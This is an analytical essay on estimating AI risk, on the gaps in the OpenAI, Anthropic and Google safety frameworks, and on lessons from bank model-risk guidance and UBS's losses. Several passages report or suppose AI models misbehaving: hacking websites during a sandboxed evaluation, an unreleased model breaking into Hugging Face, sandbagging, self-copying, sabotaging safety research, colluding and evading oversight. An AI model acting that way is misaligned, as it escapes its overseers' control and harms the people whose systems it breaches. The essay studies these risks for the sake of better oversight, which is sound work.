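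Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may think they agree. If they write down their estimates, and one expects $50 million of damage per attack while the other expects $500 million, they know to discuss the damage per attack next.

The usual objection is that sparse data make such figures falsely precise. Rare, enormous losses illustrate the problem. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks cost $50 million each and the remaining one costs $20 billion. The true average is then about $250 million. At four successes a year, five years of records would contain 20 attacks, with an 82% chance that none was the enormous one. In that case, an analyst would report an average of $50 million, a fifth of the true figure, with no sign of the error in the data. Experts' ranges don't solve this, because experts are just as likely to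 have seen only the ordinary attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accepts that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. It cites the British government's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. Bands are easier to defend than point estimates and still allow comparisons between risks.

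How much precision a company needs depends on the decision. Suppose it knows only that a model adds between $10 million and $1 billion a year in expected losses. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the added loss is worth buying anywhere in that range. But if a regulator limits the added loss to $100 million a year, the company can't tell from the same estimate whether it may release the model. So rough numbers are much better for choosing safeguards than for proving that a model is safe enough.

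### When the inputs are right and the answer is wrong

Better data would narrow the ranges but would not fix an estimate that leaves something out. Even if every figure in the invented example were exactly right (100 attacks, success rates of 4% and 6%, and $50 million per success), the estimated added loss of $100 million could still be far from the truth.

The analyst may have missed a type of attacker. Suppose the 100 attacks all come from professional gangs, but AI also lets amateurs try for the first time. If amateurs make 200 attempts a year and 1% succeed, they add two successes and another $100 million, which doubles the estimate. Murray and colleagues find this kind of change hard to handle because the baseline is zero. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to guess the number of amateur attempts directly.

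Omitting a route into the victim's systems has a similar effect. Suppose the chance of breaking in through a software flaw is 4% without AI and 6% with it, and the gang can also telephone an employee and talk them into revealing a password. The call works 1% of the time without AI and 5% with it, and the two routes are independent. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.99), or about 5.0%, without AI, and 1 − (0.94 × 0.95), or 10.7%, with it. The added loss is about $287 million, almost three times the original estimate. Statisticians can include a "leak" term to allow for routes that nobody has modeled. Murray and colleagues call this term important but set it to zero to keep their first version simple.

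Successful attacks can also make further attacks more likely. A gang that succeeds gains money to spend and stolen passwords to sell, and other gangs copy it. If each success leads to an average of half another success, which leads to a quarter of another, and so on, the total number of successes doubles, and so does the added loss, to $200 million. Murray and colleagues don't model one link of this kind, in which a higher chance of success attracts more attackers.

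Such links can make the worst years much worse even when they don't change the average. If 100 attacks succeed or fail independently at a rate of 6%, losses will reach $1 billion less than once in 500,000 years. Suppose instead that in one year out of ten the attackers find a flaw that most of their victims share, and 42% of attacks succeed, while in other years only 2% do. The average is still 6%, but about once a decade losses reach roughly $2.1 billion. A company that publishes only the expected loss would report $300 million a year in both cases.

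Finally, the $50 million may leave out some of the harm. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, though they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. If one successful attack in ten closes a hospital's emergency department and five patients die each time, the two extra successes a year cause one extra death a year on average. An analyst could add a dollar value for that death to the total, but many people would rather see it reported separately.

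Omissions can also make an estimate too high. Murray and colleagues left out most of what defenders would do with AI. If defenders used the same model to fix their software, and the success rate fell to 3% instead of rising to 6%, the model would prevent $50 million of losses a year. So an analyst can't assume that the true risk is higher than an estimate just because the estimate is incomplete.

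### Writing down disasters that haven't happened

Analysts have to think of a missing scenario before they can include it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from AI. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, but that rule is little help if nobody can list the outcomes. The paper also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that future disasters will resemble past ones.

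Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They want the two groups to be independent, and the stories to describe in detail the causes and what might have limited the damage. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. Each round would move some events from what Carpenter and colleagues call "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". Vivid stories tend to make people overestimate a danger, but they expect the underwriting to limit this by making someone state how implausible the story is.

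Their model for this is a request the US government has made of insurers. It asked them to estimate what they would have to pay in claims if a car bomb went off at a named corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, scattering radioactive cesium over the city in a light southwesterly wind. Such a bomb had never gone off, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area, so they could give a useful estimate.

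The precedent supports only half of the proposal, however, because the government asked the insurers what the bomb would cost, not how likely it was. For AI catastrophes, the probability is harder to estimate than the cost, and underwriters have no claims history to draw on. Still, even very rough probabilities can show that a scenario is too important to leave out. Suppose the writers come up with five disasters, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $20 billion. Together they add $100 million a year in expected losses, as much as the AI-assisted attacks in the earlier example. An analyst who looked only at the historical record would probably count them as zero.

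### How Anthropic structures its misalignment estimate

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic broke down the risk from misaligned models in much the same way as Murray and colleagues break down an attack, but it did the sum in words. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its internal reasoning works toward something that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from such reasoning after safeguards, and separates the misalignment that it already knows about from two unknown kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many situations, so testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind:

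expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table shows how Anthropic grades these factors, going by the claims that thezvi quotes from its report.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
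| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate grade | Low | Likely |

None of these entries is a number. The report does include numbers elsewhere, but they measure models' ability. For example, on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, its unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reader can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" without first assigning numbers to them, and if "very unlikely" could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the product could vary by a factor of 100.

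The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim has a 10% chance of being false. If it is true, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1% and safeguards fail 20% of the time. If it is false, the chance is 20% and safeguards fail 90% of the time. An analyst who averages each factor first and then multiplies gets 2.9% × 27%, or about 0.8%. Multiplying the factors within each case and then averaging gives the correct answer, about 2.0%.

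Anthropic also addresses omissions explicitly, which most risk estimates do not. It lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and separately claims that this list is sufficient. thezvi disputes that claim, arguing that success against those eight dangers is little evidence of safety from a ninth that Anthropic never considered. He also objects that the threat model covers intentional harm but excludes honest mistakes, whereas much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was, in his reading, incidental.

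Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a "very low" risk from the listed pathways, but graded it "low" because it was unsure of its own reasoning. thezvi would have done the same. He adds that the overall grade couldn't have been lower, because Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Raising a grade to allow for doubt is sensible, but Anthropic hasn't defined the distance between "very low" and "low", so nobody can tell how much doubt it has allowed for.

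### Perplexity as a yardstick

A company could limit how capable its models become instead of listing threats. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

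Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text once it has finished pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time they began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

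The advantage of such a limit over a list of tracked risks is that it restrains models whose dangers nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't measure the size of any danger.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

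| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. A rule forbidding any loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four.

Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Pachocki had proposed using loss along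 with other measurements, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved an estimated 52% as fast as the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that evidence, freezing perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit meant they could improve only through the later stages of training. If it does apply, companies would have about twice as long to prepare for any given level of capability.

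## Mapping what a framework leaves out

A safety framework mainly protects people from the harms on its list. If a model reaches none of the capability thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. Google's reason is that a model without those abilities shouldn't be able to contribute much to a serious harm. This reasoning holds only if the thresholds cover every serious harm, and Google writes that it is still assessing whether there are others.

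### Comparing three companies

An auditor who wants to find what a framework omits needs a list of harms from somewhere else, because the company's own headings show only what it included. The table below takes ten harms and gives each company one of five labels for each:

- **Estimated:** the company says it judges how likely and how large the harm is, and not only what its models can do.
- **Threshold:** the company has set a level of model ability that calls for action, without claiming to estimate the harm.
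- **Exploratory:** the company lists the risk but calls its approach provisional, or is still working out how to assess it.
- **Other policy:** the company deals with the risk by name somewhere else.
- **Absent:** the framework has no category for the risk, although a general rule may still apply to it.

The labels for OpenAI are based on both the 2025 Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Those for Anthropic are based on version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, and its Risk Reports. Google's framework is version 3.1, from April 2026, and also applies to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

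| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Estimated | Estimated | Threshold, two tiers |
| Nuclear weapons | Exploratory | Absent | Threshold, two tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Estimated | Other policy | Threshold |
| Manipulation | Exploratory | Absent | Exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Estimated | Estimated | Threshold |
| Loss of control | Estimated, but tiers mostly exploratory | Estimated | Threshold, lower tier |
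| Surveillance | Absent | Other policy | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Partly, under automated research | Absent |
| Harm to users' mental health | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Interactions among many AI agents | Absent | Partly, under loss of control | Absent |

The label "estimated" suggests more precision than these frameworks provide. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of these harms, but its framework gives no figures, and Anthropic states its results in words such as "very low". The label also covers very different amounts of work. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in August 2026 Anthropic formalized its argument about misalignment much more than its arguments about weapons or automated research.

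A few cells required judgment. OpenAI says it estimates a group of risks that includes nuclear weapons, but none of its tiers for that group mentions them, so "exploratory" seems a fairer label. Its treatment of loss of control is also less settled than the label suggests. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's watch list in 2025 included models that deliberately underperform on tests, copy themselves, or undermine safeguards. A year later, OpenAI had three tiers for loss of control, but it describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

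All three companies cover biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and loss of control, but none has a category for users' mental health. Coverage of surveillance is thin, and the *International AI Safety Report* also found that existing frameworks put less emphasis on it. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered similar kinds of misuse plus loss of control.

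The rows where companies disagree are the most useful to an auditor. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic, which builds similar models, has none. Google has a threshold covering nuclear weapons, while OpenAI says it can't fully study them outside a classified setting. In each case, one of the companies may be wrong, or they may have good reasons to differ, but an outsider can reasonably ask them to explain.

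Counting categories is a poor way to compare frameworks, because they divide risks differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 report by the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion among AI systems. OpenAI would put deception and self-replication together under loss of control. Anthropic has four threat models, two of which cover biological and chemical weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Shanghai's list has no heading for nuclear weapons, surveillance or mental health, but it goes further on collusion, which it treats as a separate risk.

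### Four kinds of omission

A framework can omit a whole category of harm, a route to harm within a category it covers, a place where people use the model, or an interaction between risks. A table of categories shows only the first kind of omission.

Mental health is one category missing from these frameworks. A capability threshold would be the wrong tool for it because the danger doesn't reliably rise with a model's ability. A weaker chatbot that flatters a delusional user could do more damage than a stronger one that urges the user to see a doctor. A company would have to measure how its models behave in long conversations with vulnerable people, and how many such people use them. Even a low rate of harm could affect many people. If a chatbot had a billion users and seriously harmed one in 200,000 of them each year, it would harm 5,000 people annually.

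Anthropic's evaluations for automated research omit some routes to harm that its threshold covers. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It has a reasonable argument for starting there, since faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Still, a model might help a team design better weapons without being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, and the current evaluations wouldn't detect that help.

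A company can also drop a route to catastrophe from one version of a document to the next while keeping roughly the same heading. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. By August, if thezvi reads the new threat model correctly, such mistakes were out of scope. Nuclear weapons seem to have been dropped in a similar way. Anthropic's March 2025 policy had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current thresholds name only chemical and biological ones. An auditor should therefore compare a framework with its own earlier versions as well as with competitors' frameworks.

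Google's rules on misuse apply mainly to models that it releases. When a model reaches a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop employees from misusing a model. They may be, but a model can also do harm during testing without anybody meaning to misuse it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Google's rules for loss of control would cover some such cases, because they extend to high-risk internal uses.

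OpenAI had a narrower gap of the same kind. It had listed the right category of risk, but before the break-in it didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools, so it wasn't watching everywhere that risk could arise.

Interactions between risks are the hardest omissions to see, because each risk may look well covered on its own. Take biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company's filters protect the public only while the company controls the model. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. Imagine that unfiltered use of a model would cause 100 units of expected harm a year from biological attacks, and that filters cut this to 5. With a 2% yearly chance of theft, and counting a full year of unfiltered use if it happens, the expected harm is:

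0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9

If better hacking tools raise the chance of theft to 20%, it becomes:

0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 100 = 24

The risk from biological weapons has more than tripled, although the model has no more biological knowledge and the filters work as well as they did before. A team that estimates biological risk from tests of the model and its filters would miss the increase unless someone told them about the hacking tools.

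Companies sometimes build such a link into their frameworks, which can create a different problem. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only category in OpenAI's 2025 framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense, because a misaligned model that can hack is more dangerous than one that can't. But a model that was poor at hacking and good at deceiving its human supervisors would not trigger the safeguards. And if OpenAI underestimated a model's hacking ability, it would make the wrong decision about both cybersecurity and misalignment safeguards.

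### Google's lower tier of thresholds

Google's April 2026 update partly addresses harms that are serious but fall below a company's definition of severe. Its main thresholds, Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The update added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

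Two domains have a tracked level. A model reaches the level for weapons, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack that does significant harm. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if it is good enough at learning about its own circumstances and getting around basic oversight that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

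Before Google releases a model that reaches either level, it assesses the model's residual risk. For stealth, Google repeats the assessment periodically and includes high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's own security systems. The requirements are lighter than for the critical levels. Google doesn't require a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), set an early alert, or recommend a specific level of security against theft.

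The lower tier would probably cover the railway-station attack described earlier, in which 200 people die from a chemical agent. It would not cover a cyberattack of the same size, because cyberattacks and manipulation have only critical levels. If criminals used a model to shut down the computers of 30 hospitals for a week, and Google considered the resulting deaths significant but not severe, the model would have crossed no threshold and its risk would count as acceptable. Google writes that it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modeling develops. This suggests the company started with the domains it understood best, which is no reason to think moderate cyberattacks matter less than moderate chemical attacks.

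### Cyber risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers people who use a model to attack computers. In the October 2024 version, the company listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them.

Anthropic defends its short list by saying it wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritizes most. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a wave of ransomware could cost billions of dollars and still not qualify. In February, Anthropic similarly limited its first Risk Report under the new policy to a small number of "particularly salient" catastrophic risks. The policy also requires each Risk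 Report to explain the criteria the company used to choose its threat models, which is more than most companies promise.

Six months later, Anthropic raised its rating for a different risk, misalignment, to "low", and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's own models had hacked real websites during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has headings on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) and on monitoring models during training and evaluations. February's report had neither. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post by a security blogger, calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the company's report and objects that cyber risk still has no chapter, rating or threshold.

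The objection is weaker than it sounds because it conflates two risks. The first is that a model hacks something without being asked to. Anthropic covers much of this under misalignment, and its February report described a model exploiting security flaws as a form of sabotage. The second is that a criminal or a government uses a model to attack someone, and only this risk is missing from the threat models. Anthropic can consistently treat the incidents as evidence about misalignment and still think that criminal hacking isn't catastrophic enough for the list.

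Still, both risks depend largely on the same hacking ability. A model that can break into real websites from a test environment can probably help a criminal break into a hospital. The incidents should therefore have made Anthropic more worried about misuse as well, but it had no misuse rating to raise. Someone who reads only the ratings would learn that the risk of misalignment had gone up, but nothing about the risk from hackers.

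Anthropic's own reasoning about sabotage also makes the exclusion harder to defend. In February it argued that sabotage by AI models belonged on the list because it could make other catastrophes much more likely. If sabotage made them 50% more likely, Anthropic reasoned, its expected harm would be about half that of those catastrophes. By the same arithmetic, if AI-assisted hackers made the same catastrophes 20% more likely, for instance by stealing models and removing their safeguards, hacking would carry a fifth of their expected harm, even before counting the damage from ordinary cyberattacks. Anthropic could answer that it already considers theft of its models under its weapons thresholds, and that the same models help defenders. Those are good reasons to think the added risk is small, but they would be more persuasive in a chapter that estimated that risk.

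OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what a threshold would add. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, and outsiders could check its actions against its promises. Anthropic can be just as cautious without a threshold. For example, it has no plans to release its powerful Model 2. But nobody outside the company can say what result on a hacking test would lead it to hold back the next model.

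A threshold is no guarantee, of course. OpenAI had one for cybersecurity when its model broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether another policy fills the gap

Companies usually answer complaints about a missing risk by pointing to another policy. An auditor should check whether that policy names the risk, whether it requires the company to act at a particular point, and whether the company reports on the results. Google, for example, writes that its other safety practices address risks outside its framework. That is too vague for an auditor to count surveillance or mental health as covered.

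Anthropic has a better answer for cyber misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people abused its models. The report also tries to measure "uplift", how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Anthropic sees a greater danger in AI making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper than in AI producing new hacking tools in bulk.

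In one respect this is better evidence than a capability test, because it concerns what attackers have done rather than what a model could do. It is also closer to the definition of a quantified risk, which compares harm with and without AI. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches. If the number of cases doubled from one report to the next, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have become twice as good at finding it. The report also covers only past misuse, so it can't provide advance warning about a model that Anthropic hasn't released yet. And the policy doesn't set a level of uplift that would require the company to change its safeguards or delay a release.

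Surveillance gets similar treatment. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has blocked attempts to use its models for surveillance, cyberattacks and research that could have led to biological weapons. So the company looks for surveillance misuse and tells the public about some of it, but has no threshold for it. This may be the right approach, since the danger depends more on the customer than on the model. A commitment to regularly report how many cases the company finds and how many accounts it closes, with an estimate of how many cases it misses, might be more useful than a threshold.

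OpenAI's approach to manipulation leaves a larger gap. It relies on usage rules and investigations, which include no threshold that would make OpenAI hesitate before releasing an unusually manipulative model. Google has such a threshold, although it calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

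Legal compliance documents may fill other gaps. Anthropic, for instance, addresses the specific thresholds in California's SB 53 in separate documents, which an auditor should read before concluding that the company has no standard for a particular harm. But a heading in such a document doesn't establish that a standard exists, since the section under it may be empty, as OpenAI's tier for manipulation is.

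No single company's policy can cover interactions among many AI agents. In February, Anthropic considered whether its models could collude to undermine its safety tests and argued that they had limited opportunity to do so, but this addresses only collusion inside one company. If thousands of businesses used agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to buy and sell electricity, the agents' responses to one another's bids could cause a shortage even if each model had passed all its developer's tests. Under the current frameworks, no developer would have had to test the models together, and none would have to report the shortage as a failure of its own model.

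## Bank guidance on model risk and the losses from omitted risks

Since 2011, American supervisors have given banks detailed guidance on how to check the quantitative models they rely on, such as VaR formulas and forecasts of loan defaults. "Model" here does not mean an AI model. The guidance deals with model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. It doesn't apply to AI developers, but they face much the same problem, and banks have already tried the remedies. Two large banks got into serious trouble while the guidance was in force.

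### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk on April 4, 2011. Its common name, SR 11-7, is the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives the details and traces model risk to two causes. Either a model contains errors and gives wrong answers even for its intended purpose, or people use a sound model for a purpose it wasn't designed for or misunderstand its limits.

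Regulators asked banks to start by stating clearly what each model is for, and to write down its limitations and main assumptions so that a newcomer could understand how it works. Developers should check that their data resemble the bank's own portfolio, and record any substitute they use for data they don't have. They should also test the model with extreme inputs to find out where it stops working.

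People who didn't build the model and have no stake in its approval should then validate it by examining the theory and the choice of variables, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The supervisors asked banks to review every model at least once a year. If a bank had too little data to validate a model properly, it was supposed to record that, tell senior managers, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls.

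Each bank was also asked to keep an inventory of its models, including those under development and those recently retired. The inventory lists each model's purpose, the restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. One party keeps a list for the whole firm, partly so that the bank can see risks that involve several models. If ten models rely on the same forecast of house prices, separate reviews might pass all ten, even though one bad forecast would make them all wrong at once.

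The guiding principle is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. A reviewer needs all three, because a junior analyst who spots a flaw may have no power to get it fixed, and a head of trading who has that power earns more when the risk looks small. The supervisors warned in particular against relying on a model's users to criticize it, since they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. They also suggested judging a reviewer's standing by whether the bank has changed models, or stopped using them, because of a review.

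### What replaced it in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but lets banks decide how thoroughly to check each model. They should base this on the model's materiality, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output and what the output is used for. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than note that it exists and watch for changes that would make it material.

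The new guidance omits much of the detail in the old. According to a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text sets no timetable for validation, drops specific board duties such as approving policies every year, and no longer suggests tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. It also defines "model" more narrowly, excluding simple arithmetic such as people do in spreadsheets.

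The supervisors expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because, the supervisors write, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion concerns banks' own use of AI, such as an agent that assesses loan applications. Banks are supposed to govern such tools through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, mentions a plan to ask for information on the subject. In American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a columnist accepts that the old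 rules fitted AI badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. Much like AI companies with risks outside their frameworks, the supervisors say that other policies cover what the guidance omits, though they did at least name the omissions and explain them.

### Which checks can find a missing factor

Most of what SR 11-7 asked for applied only once a model existed. The table sorts the guidance's main checks by whether they could reveal a risk factor that the model omits.

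| Check | What the reviewer does | Could it reveal a missing factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the bank's models | No: a risk that nobody models has no entry |
| Process verification | Confirms that data and code are as designed | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes the inputs and watches the output | No: it covers only the inputs the model has |
| Review of the concept | Questions the choice of variables | Yes, if the reviewer knows the business |
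| Benchmarking | Compares the model with another one | Yes, unless both leave out the same thing |
| Monitoring for change | Looks for new products, customers or markets | Yes, if somebody connects the change to the model |
| Analysis of overrides | Studies cases where staff overruled the model | Sometimes: repeated corrections in one direction are a clue |
| Back-testing | Compares forecasts with results | Yes, but only after the factor has moved |

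Suppose the bond desk whose VaR model omits the extra yield that companies pay has a portfolio whose value moves with ordinary interest rates by a standard deviation of $2 million a day. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the model gives a 99% VaR of about $4.7 million. In a quiet year, the extra yield adds independent movements with a standard deviation of only $0.3 million. The desk should then lose more than its VaR on about 2.7 days a year instead of 2.5, a difference too small for any back-test to detect. If the standard deviation from the extra yield rises to $3 million, the desk will exceed its VaR on about 25 days a year. A back-test would detect this, but only after the bank had taken the losses.

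A reviewer with a second model that included the extra yield could have found the gap during the quiet year by asking what would happen in a turbulent year, when the true VaR would be about $8.4 million.

The 2011 attachment mentions missing factors directly in two places. When results fall outside the forecast range, banks should investigate whether the cause is "the omission of material factors from the model". When they describe a model's uncertainty, they can sometimes quantify it by assessing the potential impact of factors the model doesn't fully include. The 2026 discussion of validation includes neither point, though a bank could still do both by following its general advice to understand a model's limitations.

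Even the 2011 version contained no instruction for banks to start from their business activities and list the risks they had no model for. A validator assigned to a model of loan defaults might do excellent work and never be asked about a risk that no model covers.

### UBS and the positions that disappeared from its reports

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion on mortgage-related investments in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, investigated the causes in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The largest source of loss was a $50 billion holding of "super-senior" securities, on which UBS wrote down $21.7 billion.

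To create such a security, a bank pools bonds backed by mortgages and sells claims on the pool in layers. The bottom layers absorb losses first, and the super-senior layer at the top loses money only once the others are gone. Rating agencies gave super-senior layers their highest grade, AAA. These layers paid so little interest that outside investors didn't much want them, so UBS kept the ones it made. UBS also bought $20.8 billion of them from third parties, according to its report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

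For the largest group of these securities, UBS typically bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, and its traders then considered the position fully hedged. UBS had chosen the amount of protection by analyzing past price movements, which had been small. On a $100 million position with 4% protection, a 3% fall in value would cost the bank nothing, but a 40% fall would cost it $36 million. By the end of 2007, the thinly protected group accounted for about 63% of the super-senior losses.

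The missing factor was a fall in price larger than the protection. UBS treated the positions as "VaR neutral", so they didn't appear in its key internal risk reports. Senior managers saw mortgage exposure only after hedges were subtracted, including the thin ones. For most business lines, UBS set no limit on the face value of such holdings. In May 2007 the bond business's managers expected more growth and thought they would need a much higher VaR limit.

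The regulator found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. But internal auditors had told a risk committee that a AAA rating on a super-senior security is less reassuring than one on an ordinary bond, because the layers below it can disappear suddenly in a falling market. The regulator found no follow-up. The committee ordered a deeper study of the bank's trading positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS staff had also considered harsher settings for their risk models and rejected them as unrealistic.

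*UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press account of the bank's own findings, adds that UBS's analysts were warning about the subprime market while its trading teams asked for higher limits. But the regulator notes that the analysts hadn't expected AAA securities to lose value and so gave no warning about them. Someone who had read everything the analysts wrote would have worried about mortgages in general but might still have kept the $50 billion.

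A plain statement of how much UBS owned would have helped it more than a better formula, because the holding was enormous by face value but close to nothing by VaR. The same difference matters for the materiality test in SR 26-2. UBS's super-senior securities would have ranked near the top if a bank measured a model's importance by the size of the portfolio behind it, but near the bottom if it relied on the model's own estimate of the risk.

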